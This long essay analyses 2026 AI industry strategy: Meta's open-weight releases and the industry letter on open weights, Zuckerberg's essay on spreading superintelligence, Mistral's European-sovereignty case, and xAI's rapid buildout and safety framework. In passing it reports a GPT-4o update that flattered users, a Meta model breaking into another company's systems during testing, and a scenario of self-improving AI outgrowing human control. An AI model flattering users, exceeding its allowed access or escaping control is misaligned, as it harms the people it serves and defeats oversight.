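Wang has since said that, for reasons of security and performance, Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Kitson contrasts this with Zuckerberg's recent warning that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. The two statements are compatible, since Meta sells access to Muse Wonder rather than keeping it secret. But customers who pay for access can lose it whenever the owner chooses, and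 Zuckerberg complained in 2024 about this kind of dependence on Apple.

### The letter of July 2026

Meta returned to open weights during a political fight over them. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, an open model nearly as capable as the best American models, and the Trump administration was considering action against such models. On 24 July, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, published a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang shared it in his first post on X. By 3 August, more than 270 organisations, including Meta, had signed, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

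The signatories argue on economic grounds that open weights let a start-up or university build on an advanced model without paying to train one. They also argue that customers can keep their data on their own machines and change suppliers without losing what they have built, and that when several companies can host the same model, they compete on price.

Their safety case is more contentious. The signatories argued that outside researchers can find faults in an open model, and that people defending against hackers need tools as good as the hackers' own. They also argued that closed models can be stolen or fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that a country relying on a few of them is vulnerable if any one fails. They admitted that a developer loses control of the weights on release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

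Much of the case for open weights rests on a comparison with open-source software, but the comparison only partly holds. When someone finds a bug in ordinary code, they can point to the faulty lines, and responsible users install the fix. Nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way, though researchers can still learn a lot by experimenting on them. And if the developer releases a safer version, someone who wants the model's dangerous abilities will keep the old copy.

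Anthropic refused to sign. OpenAI and Google held back at first but signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business.

Amodei answered on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated banning open weights, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, a danger that doesn't depend on whether the weights are open. The most dangerous model might be one a lab trained in secret for the Chinese army. He also fears that criminals will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open weights may increase that risk, he wrote, but forbidding American businesses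 to use them would not stop criminals.

He again called for chip controls, limits on distillation and compulsory safety tests for both open and closed models, rather than a ban. He also rejected two of the letter's claims, that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

Compulsory testing could still amount to a ban on the strongest open models. If testers assume that someone will remove a model's safeguards, an open model may fail where a closed one with the same abilities passes. Amodei replies that tests should determine whether open models are riskier, and that researchers may find ways to make them safer. That is reasonable, but it means the signatories had a real reason to worry, even though Anthropic wanted no ban.

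The best defence of a release is often that it adds little to what people can already download. Muse Spark Open trailed two Chinese models, so it gave an attacker hardly anything new. But every lab slightly behind the leader can make this argument, citing the previous release to justify its own.

The two sides also disagreed about distillation. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, was surprised that the signatories defended it. They called it a widely used technique and wanted targeted laws against unlawful copying. In August Zuckerberg went further and defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Two months later Meta set conditions on how others may use the outputs of Muse Spark Open.

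OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing, since neither had to open its best model. Anthropic was in much the same commercial position but refused to sign, while it was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Its refusal is some evidence of conviction, though Amodei's own proposals would help Anthropic against its Chinese competitors.

### Superintelligence for everyone

Zuckerberg published his fullest argument on 10 August, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that because people want different and often incompatible things, any single superintelligence would have to put some people's values above others', so it could not be benevolent to everyone. Democracies deal with this conflict by dividing power among people and institutions that check each other. Zuckerberg concludes that the safest course is to give everyone a superintelligent agent that pursues its owner's goals,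 within legal and safety limits.

The first step of Zuckerberg's argument is too weak to support his conclusion. No government can satisfy everyone, but some are far better than others, and people who disagree about nearly everything can still want an AI that doesn't kill them. Platformer objects that Zuckerberg turns safety into a question of who holds power, when the more basic question is whether anyone can control these systems. If a billion agents run on the same model and share a hidden fault, they will not keep each other in check. Zuckerberg's best answer is that several labs should build models with different values, which would help if the labs' methods did not produce the same faults.

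He also argues that people will not trust agents that act against their interests, so if billions of people use and scrutinise these agents, the problem of aligning them to individuals must have been solved. There is good reason to doubt this, because an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter its users, and trial users liked it.

Zuckerberg uses thought experiments to argue for spreading power. In one, a person who alone had a superintelligent lawyer could win cases they deserved to lose. If everyone had such a lawyer, he argues, courts would be fairer than they are now, because money and skill would matter less. This is his most persuasive example, partly because courts have rules and a judge. When both sides have equally good lawyers, the judge can decide on the merits, but few other contests have a judge.

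The lawyers would also have to be equally good. Meta plans to offer agents for free and auction extra computing power, so a rich litigant could pay for a lawyer that thinks for longer. This pricing would create broad but unequal access, a case that PPC Land notes Zuckerberg leaves out when he compares one person having superintelligence with everyone having it.

He argues similarly about cybersecurity. One person with a superintelligent AI hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and fix the weaknesses first. He cites Hugging Face, which used open models to patch its systems after a security incident that summer. In the long run he may well be right, because a programmer can check code before releasing it, and AI may eventually prove most code secure.

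The danger is greatest before systems are fixed, because an attacker needs only one weakness and a hospital may take months to update its machines. Zuckerberg proposes that labs share unfinished versions of new models with the government, so that engineers can protect critical systems before the public gets access. He also says defenders must always have more power and resources than the people they are defending against. These proposals are sensible, but they rely on giving defenders an advantage, which equal access alone would not provide.

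Zuckerberg's argument is weaker on biology. He says the risk calls for extra humility because there are few precedents. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because it is less profitable than cyberattacks. He favors controlling physical materials and speeding up the approval of new treatments, and says he would change strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge".

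Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't change strategy in that way, whereas a company that sells access can block requests or withdraw the model. Amodei had raised the problem two weeks earlier, warning that a capable model might let someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to deliver. If he is right about the materials, Zuckerberg's main safeguard fails as well. Neither offers much evidence about the materials, though that question matters more to the case for open weights than anything in the lawyer example.

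Zuckerberg is at his most candid in the essay's passage on self-improving AI, which is also the part that most weakens his argument. He accepts that a lab will fall behind unless it lets its AI direct a substantial share of the lab's computing power towards improving itself. Such a system might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. A system with 1% of the world's computing power would then produce slightly more intelligence than the other 99% combined, and so become the single superintelligence he fears.

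Zuckerberg's remedy is for Meta, other frontier labs and cloud companies to build enough computing capacity to keep up in self-improvement, while devoting the significant majority of it to people's own goals. That would not be enough by itself to keep people in control. If Meta gave 10% of its chips to a self-improving system and 90% to people's agents, and only the system became 100 times as efficient, the system would have about 92% of Meta's effective computing power. People would keep control only if their agents received the improvements almost at once, and he does not explain how that would happen.

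He adds that several labs might reach self-improvement at about the same time and keep each other in check. But then everyone's safety would depend on a few very rich companies, and a person running an open model on a laptop would contribute little to it.

### Access and power

Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* makes the main criticism, that "access is not power". An essay in Tech Policy Press attributes this to companies' control of the data centres, energy and huge stores of data that the agents need. Roy Austin, formerly Meta's head of civil rights, points out in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* (Austin, 2026) that 22% of Americans have no broadband at home and a third of the world's people have no internet access. He also doubts that anyone should trust a free assistant if advertisers can pay to influence its recommendations.

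This criticism applies mainly to agents that Meta runs. Someone who downloads Muse Glimmer can use it without Meta's servers or advertisements, and Meta can't switch it off. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes Matt Lane of the campaign group Fight for the Future, who agreed with Zuckerberg for similar reasons that open models are important, but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's models.

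Austin raises another problem. Meta wants agents to share their users' goals, and some users want to bully people or spread lies. Meta can enforce rules against this on its own platforms, but it has little power over what people do with downloaded weights.

Others doubt that Meta can control what it builds. Days before the essay, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a security test, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, asked what made Meta think that it or anyone could control something far more capable.

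Zuckerberg's one concession about his own power is that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for new models and review whether each release meets them. But he controls a majority of shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors who would be checking him.

### Why Meta closed its models and reopened some

LeCun's belief in open research has the longest record. He had run a lab on that principle for nearly a decade before Llama, although publishing also helped him recruit academics. Zuckerberg's belief in spreading power is harder to date. He argued in the 2024 letter that wide access would let large institutions, with more computing power, keep bad actors in check. The idea therefore predates his 2026 answer to the White House, but he had always presented it alongside Meta's commercial interests.

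By Zuckerberg's own account, Meta also gave up little by being open. That changed when Meta began selling developers access to Muse Wonder, because releasing the model's weights would reduce those sales. Meta has not released them. Three days after sales began, it released the weights of an older, weaker model, and larger companies that deploy that model have to negotiate terms.

Bernoff, in *Why I don’t trust Mark Zuckerberg and his “AI future for everyone”*, writes that leaders restrict access to paying customers while laggards like Meta "empower everyone" to improve their position. That explanation fits Meta's behavior in August 2026 but not in April, when it kept Muse Spark closed even though it was still behind. Google may be a better comparison, since it too earns most of its money from advertising. It publishes the weights of its small Gemma models and keeps its best Gemini models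 closed, and Meta now divides its models in much the same way.

The timing also suggests a commercial motive. Within four months of closing Muse Spark, Meta was promising to open a newer version, though it should have become more cautious as its models improved if safety had been the main reason for closing them. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, Zuckerberg now said he was "more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks others raise. Over the same period, Chinese open models had gained ground, and Meta's capital spending had reached $31 billion a quarter, leaving only $784 million in free cash flow. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta was trying to regain momentum and reassure investors. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) presents the move as a way to get Meta's AI onto hardware that other companies control.

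Axios reported in April, three months before Kimi K3 and the industry letter, that Meta planned to resume open releases, so the reopening was not just a reaction to that summer's events.

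## Mistral and European independence in AI

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. They worried about Europe's dependence on American companies, which supply most of its cloud computing, much as Zuckerberg worried about Meta's dependence on Apple. Europeans call the remedy digital sovereignty, meaning a country's or region's ability to run vital technology without depending on foreign suppliers. Mistral's founders believe in this goal and also use it to market their company's products.

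### What the founders learned at DeepMind and Meta

Mistral's three founders had all helped to show that a small model can outperform a big one. Mensch was one of the lead researchers on Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model. The computing needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of weights multiplied by the amount of training text. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens (fragments of words). With about the same amount of computing, the team trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher on most tests. Chinchilla also took about a quarter as much computing to run, because the work of producing each token grows with the number of weights.

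Lample and Lacroix took the idea further at Meta, where they led the development of the first LLaMA. Its 13-billion-parameter version beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most benchmarks.

Mistral's three founders had been discussing since 2021 how to steer the field back towards open models, according to Contrary Research's *Mistral AI*. They had no company to promote at the time, so the discussions are useful evidence of what they believed. However, Contrary is an investment firm and published its account after Mistral had succeeded.

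In spring 2023 Mistral's founders wrote a seven-page pitch to investors, the *mistral.ai strategic memo*. They argued that an oligopoly was forming, that most of the value in generative AI would go to the few teams able to train models, and that all the major ones were American. Unlike those companies, Mistral would publish some models, give paying customers the weights of other models, and train small models that offered the most quality for their cost. The founders called openness an "ideological differentiator" from OpenAI, and in the same paragraph said it would attract top researchers and bring in business.

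Investors put €105 million into Mistral in June 2023, before it had a product. Lightspeed, an American firm, led the round, as it announced in *Building With Mistral* (2023).

The memo to investors discusses Europe heavily. Mistral AI's *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), the founding post that the company published for developers in September, argues at length for open models and never mentions Europe. Both messages could be honest, but the difference makes it harder to know which belief mattered more to the founders.

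### Three arguments that lead to different decisions

Mistral's leaders tend to mix three arguments. One is that open weights are good for science and security. Meta and its co-signatories made a similar argument in 2026. In its founding post, Mistral also said that community development was the surest way to fight censorship and bias. Anyone who believes this should publish weights for everyone, as Mistral did with its first model.

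A company can also think that customers should control the models they depend on, without wanting to publish anything. If a bank wants this control, Mistral can give the weights to the bank alone, under a paid contract. The founders promised in the memo that customers would always have access to the weights, whether or not Mistral published them. The argument for customer control also explains Forge, which Mistral launched in March 2026 to help companies build models from their own internal knowledge.

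To avoid relying on American or Chinese companies, Europe needs its own AI supplier, but that supplier could keep its model weights secret. The argument for independence led Mistral to build data centres, ask governments to buy European, and turn away potential acquirers.

The arguments can conflict. In November 2026 the Chinese business site Huxiu reported that a Mistral customer had halved its costs by replacing Mistral's models with three open Chinese ones, Qwen, GLM and Kimi, running on European servers. The customer kept open weights and control over its model but gave up the European supplier, evidently because it did not think having one was worth paying twice as much.

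### Why Mensch sees no reason to hold models back

Mensch told the New York Times in April 2024 that all the talk of AGI was about creating God, and that as an atheist he did not believe in AGI. Labs that withhold models usually fear a sudden jump to systems nobody can control. If no such jump is coming, they lose their main reason for withholding models.

He applied this to hacking in May 2026, when he testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence. The transcript, Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), records that when asked about Anthropic's Mythos, he accused an American competitor of "marketing de la peur" (marketing through fear). He said models had been getting better at finding software flaws for six months, but steadily, predictably and at every company at once. He added that Mistral's models could find all the flaws Mythos was credited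 with finding.

That last claim is weaker than it sounds, because a flaw is easier to find once someone has announced it exists. Finding flaws is also only part of an attack. Nolan (2026), in *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*, reports that in tests Mythos could exploit flaws and run whole attacks by itself. A steady increase in ability can still reach a dangerous level. If rivals are a few months behind, a lab that waits gives defenders those months to repair their systems.

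Mistral also gives up little by holding Mensch's view, since its models trail the frontier and nobody is asking it to withhold them. The founders had been more cautious in the memo, where they named safety as one of their guiding aims and promised to release models in stages, after outside testers had checked them for bad behaviour. But the American investor a16z listed "less restrictive filtering" among the models' attractions in *Investing in Mistral*, its explanation of why it had backed the company.

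He does expect AI to be disruptive. He warned the inquiry about lost jobs, competition for electricity and a services trade deficit that could grow fivefold in five years, and he called the combination explosive. A European supplier could plausibly reduce these dangers, or at least profit from them.

### From a free download to paid licences and back

On 27 September 2023 Mistral posted a link that let anyone download Mistral 7B. The model had 7 billion weights and, in the company's own tests, beat every open model with up to 13 billion. It scored above 60% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Two years earlier, the smallest model to score that high was Gopher, which was 40 times larger.

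Five months later, on 26 February 2024, Mistral launched its best model, Mistral Large, without publishing the weights. The same day, it announced that it would offer its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft invested €15 million. Many developers felt betrayed. But the founders had told investors the year before that the strongest models would stay "reserved for negotiated access", so withholding the weights was part of the original plan. Mistral kept its promise about control by offering to install the model on the systems of customers with sensitive work.

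Its licences have varied a great deal since then.

| Date | Model | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | Apache 2.0, which allows any use, including commercial |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | Weights not published |
| May 2024 | Codestral, for programming | Weights free for research and testing; commercial use needs a paid licence |
| July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | Weights free for research; commercial use needs a paid licence |
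| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | Apache 2.0 |
| March 2026 | Mistral Small 4 | Apache 2.0 |
| March 2026 | Voxtral TTS, for speech | Weights published, but no commercial use |
| May 2026 | Mistral Medium 3.5 | A modified version of the permissive MIT licence |

The terms for the 2026 models come from rgb.ir's *What Mistral AI builds*, which adds that Mistral still does not publish the weights for its current Codestral.

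Mistral charged for commercial use of its largest models in 2024 but released the next one in December 2025 under Apache 2.0, which allows free commercial use. In between, Chinese labs began releasing very strong models under permissive licences. Few companies will pay to use a model's weights if they can download better ones for free, so Mistral probably returned to Apache 2.0 more because of competition than because of any new conviction.

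By then Mistral was also making much larger models. Large 3 has 675 billion weights, almost 100 times as many as Mistral 7B, though it uses only a fraction of them for each token. Microsoft promoted it as the strongest fully open model developed outside China. Mistral made a similar claim in October 2026 for Large 3's successor, Mistral Large 4, nicknamed "Le Chonk", according to Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's new model* (2026). Both claims imply that the best Chinese open models are better. Nolan had judged in August that Mistral's models were not competitive with those of the leading American labs, or even some Chinese ones.

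Mistral's open models are also not entirely open. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry, Mistral gave no information about the training data. In 2023 its founders had criticised OpenAI and its competitors for not disclosing theirs, arguing that customers were relying on a machine with unidentified sources.

### The AI Act

During the 2023 negotiations over the EU's AI Act, the European Parliament wanted to put duties on companies that train general-purpose models. Cédric O, a member of Mistral's founding team who had been France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, campaigned against this. Mensch argued that the law should regulate products built with AI, not the underlying models. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed letting model makers follow codes of conduct instead.

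They lost the main argument in December, but the final law exempts open models from some of the paperwork unless they pose a "systemic risk". Less than three months later, Mistral announced its deal with Microsoft, which angered several members of the Parliament. They had heard that lighter rules would protect an independent European company, and Mistral must have been negotiating with Microsoft around the same time.

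Mensch still thinks regulation helps big American companies because they can afford lawyers and have more lobbyists in Brussels. He told the inquiry that Mistral employed five people on compliance, which is manageable for a company of 1,000 but not for a new start-up.

He does want governments to favour European suppliers. In its April 2026 playbook for European AI, Mistral AI proposed a preference in public purchasing for strategic technologies. To qualify, a company would need its seat and substantial operations in the EU, and could not be under decisive outside control. Mistral would meet these conditions, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would not, because they are controlled from outside the EU. Public bodies could still buy elsewhere if no suitable European product existed, if the need was urgent or if their systems required it. Mistral puts EU public purchasing at €2 trillion a year.

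### Is sovereignty a sales position?

The headline of Briefly's *A leading European AI startup says its edge over Silicon Valley* describes Mistral's edge as "not being American", and Mensch has said that its edge in Europe does not come from dramatically smarter models. Public bodies provide about 20% of Mistral's software revenue, half of that in France. The company works for the French armed forces and has a framework contract with Luxembourg for use across the country's central administration.

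Mensch's position on military work also suits those customers. He told the inquiry that a company has no democratic legitimacy to decide what an army may do with its products. Mistral advises on how reliable a tool is, and the ministry decides how to use it. Amodei took nearly the opposite position and lost his Pentagon business. Mensch's argument is reasonable in a democracy with working courts and a parliament, but it gives Mistral no grounds to refuse a government that misuses its models within the law. He also said that Mistral works with France's allies, so the argument has to hold in those countries too.

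The belief may be sincere even though it is good for business. Mensch testified that he turns down offers to buy the company because its mission is to stay independent, and that a founder who gets bought has in a sense failed. Selling would have made the founders very rich with little further risk, so refusing was a sacrifice at the time. It has since paid off, as Mistral's valuation rose from €12 billion in May 2026 to more than €21 billion in September, when it raised another €3 billion, according to 24matins' *Face aux géants américains, Mistral AI abat la carte européenne* (2026).

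In June, between those two dates, the US Commerce Department strengthened Mistral's case for European independence in AI by temporarily cutting off foreign access to Mythos. Huxiu says the suspension lasted 18 days and also covered Anthropic's Fable 5. European companies and governments had been seeking access to Mythos so they could find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. A month before the cutoff, Mensch had told the inquiry that essential services needed AI that nobody could switch off.

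Much of Mistral's business has nothing to do with Europe's independence, however. Nolan reports that around 40% of its revenue comes from outside Europe, though Mensch had told the inquiry the figure was 25%. In August Mistral announced a deal with HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed AI company. American and Saudi customers have no reason to pay for European sovereignty, so they are most likely paying for control over their own models.

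### American chips, American money

The more serious objection is that Mistral can't make Europe independent because it depends on American companies itself. Its computers run on Nvidia chips, it sells through Microsoft, and American venture capital funds own just under 30% of it.

Mistral has tried to bring in European money and build its own infrastructure. In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion in a €1.7 billion funding round and received a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, according to Kilo's *Europe Needs An AI Strategy*. ASML's investment bought about 11% of Mistral at a valuation of €11.7 billion.

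Mistral's founders set out to make it the most capital-efficient company in AI, but it is now investing heavily in hardware. In 2023 the company complained that "the economics of trading equity for compute are not great", as Smith (2023) reported in an article with that title. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million instead, to build a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips, according to *Mistral raised €105M at seed with 6 employees* (Dominguez, 2026). It also plans a €1.2 billion site in Sweden for 2027, and Mensch aims for a gigawatt of computing capacity by 2029.

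Mensch told the inquiry that Europe obviously could not compete without foreign suppliers. He thinks of sovereignty as bargaining power, which Europe has if it makes some of its own digital services and exports a few, but not if it imports them all. He also said that he would have been delighted to take European funds in place of Mistral's foreign investors, but that no such funds existed.

This is a good answer as far as chips are concerned. When the United States cut off Mythos, users lost it at once, but if it stopped exports of Nvidia chips, those already in Mistral's data centres would keep working and the company would fall behind gradually. ASML also gives Europe some of the bargaining power Mensch wants, because nobody can make the most advanced chips without its machines. (The Dutch government has already restricted ASML's sales to China at Washington's urging, though, so Europe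 doesn't entirely control this advantage.)

The answer works less well for Microsoft. At the same hearing, Mistral's head of public affairs, Audrey Herblin-Stoop, said that a cloud service should count as sovereign only if its data never falls under foreign jurisdiction, particularly American. Models running on Azure would fail that test. Mistral can reply that customers who care about sovereignty may run the models elsewhere, but then the protection comes from their choice of server rather than the nationality of the company that trained the model.

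### Should Europe build frontier models at all?

On 15 October 2026 Mensch published a LinkedIn essay called "Build or surrender". *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that Europe had already left the internet's platforms to others and now pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year. Mensch called leaving frontier models to the United States and China a fundamental mistake. Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, agrees. He points out that software companies now spend on AI models some of the money they used to pay engineers, and that without European models this money goes to America.

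Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has argued that Europe can gain enormously from AI without developing the most advanced technology. *Mistral-Chef* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish legal software company Legora, considers a competitive European frontier lab unrealistic and would build applications on models bought from others. The Brussels think tank Bruegel argues that this approach should work because models are becoming cheaper to train and companies can distil their rivals' models, so no lab keeps a lead for long. On this view, Europe gains little by chasing the lead.

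The June cut-off is evidence against Bruegel's view that Europe can always buy from someone. The affected model had no easy substitute for those 18 days. Open models that trail by three or four months would not have helped a bank facing an attacker with the newest model, and Mistral's would not have helped much either, because they trail too. The case for Mistral therefore depends on whether it can catch up, or at least stay close enough that losing access to the best model is tolerable.

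### Aleph Alpha's different choice

Aleph Alpha was Germany's counterpart to Mistral. Jonas Andrulis, a former Apple engineer, co-founded it in Heidelberg in 2019, four years before Mistral was founded, to give European companies and governments AI that they could control. The company trained its own large models and lobbied alongside Mistral over the AI Act. In November 2023 it announced more than $500 million in funding, though only part of that was equity investment.

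In September 2024 Andrulis said that having a European language model was not enough of a business. Aleph Alpha stopped competing to train the best general models and instead sold software that helps customers run AI, including other companies' models, under their own control. He later stepped down as chief executive.

The two companies shared a belief in sovereignty, a lobbying position and many potential customers, but they made opposite decisions about whether to compete at the frontier. Their belief in sovereignty can't explain the difference. Mistral's founders had led the training of some of the best models in the world, and investors gave them far more money, so they had better reasons to think they could compete.

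In September 2026 Aleph Alpha agreed to merge with Cohere, a Canadian company that trains models for businesses. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the combined company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. It will be worth about $20 billion, according to ServerNews' *Cohere и Aleph Alpha договорились о слиянии* (2026). The German retailer Schwarz Group, which owns Lidl, had planned to provide €500 million, but by late October it was investing billions, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert Milliarden in KI-Start-up Cohere* (2026). Cohere (2026) advertised the result as the first "transatlantic sovereign AI solution". In this sense of sovereignty, the owner no longer has to be European but can't be American or Chinese.

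### Europe's computing centres

European governments are also spending on computing power. In June 2026 France announced €655 million for AI, which Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA ?* (2026) called derisory beside American spending. The sum is also less than the €1 billion that Mistral alone planned to spend on research and development this year. In November, Xinhua reported that von der Leyen had told EU leaders of plans to spend about €30 billion on seven very large computing centres, called AI "gigafactories".

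Mensch put the cost of a gigawatt of AI computing at $50 billion over five years. At that price, €30 billion would buy about 0.7 gigawatts, which is less than Mistral hopes to have by 2029. He told the inquiry that Europe would need 400 gigawatts.

His own figures give a lower number. He expects European companies to spend about €1 trillion a year on AI within three or four years, equal to 10% of their wage bills, and he says a gigawatt brings in about €20 billion a year. At that rate, a €1 trillion market would need 50 gigawatts. Even of this smaller total, the seven gigafactories would supply less than 2%.

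He is also not sure that Europe needs giant sites. Training a large model requires many chips close together, but running one doesn't, so several 100-megawatt centres would be enough for that. Aleph Alpha's old business of running other companies' models could have used such centres, but Mistral also needs large sites because it trains its own models.

Mensch mostly wants governments to place orders. He says that multi-year commitments from customers would let Mistral borrow money and build before its competitors do. He thinks Europe has about two years to act, because France has a limited electricity surplus of around 90 terawatt-hours a year, and American companies can afford to buy it first. He estimates that electricity makes up only about 10% of the cost of producing AI output. If Europe sold its power to foreign data centres, it would receive that 10%, and most of the remaining money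 would go abroad.

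## xAI and speed

In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI took 122 days to fill a disused factory in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips. It ran many of them on gas turbines instead of waiting for the local grid to supply enough power.

Musk has warned for longer than most other lab leaders that AI could destroy humanity. That fear led him to build AI in a hurry rather than slow down, because he trusted nobody else to build it. In his view, Google could not be trusted with AI, rivals train their models to give politically slanted answers, and an AI curious about the universe would want to keep people around.

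### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk's worry about AI came partly from Hassabis. *The control key* (2023), an article in TIME, describes Hassabis warning Musk that machines might surpass people and even decide to dispose of them. Musk said nothing for almost a minute. He then invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor what it was doing.

A few weeks later he told Google co-founder Larry Page, a friend of more than ten years, about the company. They argued about AI for a long time afterwards, most famously at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley. Page described a future in which people merge with machines and several kinds of intelligence compete for resources. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. According to Musk, in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026), Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for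 caring more about humans.

The word comes from the debate over animals, where it means giving a creature's interests less weight merely because of its species. If a digital mind could suffer or enjoy its life, Page had a point that being made of silicon shouldn't make its interests count for less. But that would not entitle such minds to replace people, since someone can give their interests equal weight and still object to them killing humans.

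Musk tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014 but lost to Google, which could promise more computing power. According to the LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history, Musk may have prompted Google's interest by bragging to Page about his investment in DeepMind. A year later he was still calling Hassabis an evil genius because Hassabis had once worked on a video game called Evil Genius. Mallaby believes Musk wanted nobody to build AI if he couldn't build it himself.

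Musk said publicly in August 2014 that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He had no AI lab to promote then, so his fear of AI predates his AI business. His distrust of Google is harder to separate from rivalry. Accounts date the party where he quarrelled with Larry Page about AI to either 2013 or 2015, and only a quarrel in 2013 could have prompted his bid for DeepMind.

He has since moved some way towards Page. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, he said AI would most likely be good for mankind, but that he would want to be there to see it even if it wasn't (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). In February 2026 he told Patel it was good if intelligence continued, "ideally" including human intelligence. He still calls himself very pro-human, but he now treats human survival, once his whole argument, as the preferred version of a good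 outcome.

### A call to pause, and a company

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it. He had registered X.AI Corp. in Nevada 13 days earlier, and he announced the company in July.

He said then that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic. He also said he had been reluctant to enter the field. He believed AGI was inevitable and that spectators don't get to decide "the outcome", as Fortune (2023) quoted him. He thought the existing labs were making the problem worse. That April he had accused Microsoft and OpenAI of "training the AI to lie", according to DailyAI's *Musk's mission for xAI is to find out*.

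Musk could consistently want every lab to stop and still refuse to stop alone, as Anthropic does. But a six-month halt at the level of GPT-4 would also have helped a new company that had no model and needed time to catch up, so his signature is weak evidence of whether he believed in it. How he ran xAI is better evidence. If he joined the race only because the other labs were too careless, he should have been more careful than they were.

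### Rockets, cars and chips

Musk described his methods to Patel and the Stripe co-founder John Collison. He sets deadlines that he thinks have a 50% chance of being met. He looks for the "limiting factor", whatever is holding the company back most, and works on it until something else becomes the bigger obstacle. His example was SpaceX's Starship rocket. The company first tried to build it from carbon fibre, made very slow progress, and switched at his insistence to stainless steel, which costs about one fiftieth as much and can be welded outdoors.

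SpaceX and Tesla also make for themselves much of what other companies buy from suppliers. Tesla refines its own lithium, and Musk has talked of building a chip factory, though he admits he doesn't yet know how. xAI took the same approach by owning its data centre instead of renting space in another company's cloud.

The method depends on failures being obvious and on the builder bearing the losses. Two Starship boosters have exploded on the test stand, one of them destroying the whole facility. The failures were obvious, and SpaceX paid most of the cost. When a chatbot makes a sexual picture of a schoolgirl, the girl is the one harmed, and the company may not notice for days.

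### Colossus

xAI called its Memphis data centre Colossus. It was running by September 2024, and xAI doubled it to 200,000 chips in another 92 days. Jensen Huang, who had sold Musk the chips, said a project like the first stage would normally take about four years.

Power was the limiting factor. The first 100,000 chips needed roughly 150 megawatts, and the local utility could supply only about 8 at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the civil rights group NAACP in the dispute, counted as many as 35, enough to generate about 420 megawatts. They stood near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood that already had a lot of industrial pollution.

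xAI had no air permit for the turbines. It said they were temporary, and the county health department agreed that machines staying less than a year didn't need one. The law centre replied that federal law contains no such exemption for turbines of this size, which emit smog-forming nitrogen oxides and formaldehyde. In July 2025 the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule under which large portable turbines need permits too.

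By then xAI had trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 in Memphis and was building a second site, Colossus 2. Grok 4 briefly led Artificial Analysis's index in July 2025, two years after xAI launched. The company probably would not have caught up so fast if it had waited for the grid or for a permit. Musk's speed helped xAI reach the frontier, but it also worsened the air for the people of Boxtown.

### What happened to safety work

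In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, xAI and other labs promised to publish safety frameworks by the following February. xAI published an eight-page draft on time, but the draft applied only to unspecified future models. The company promised a final version within three months but published it after six.

The final framework, dated 20 August 2025, covers malicious use and loss of control. xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, such as requests for help with biological weapons. The model's dishonesty rate also had to be below 50% on MASK, a test that pressures models to contradict what they otherwise state as true. That limit is loose, given that xAI's founder thinks the great danger is an AI that lies.

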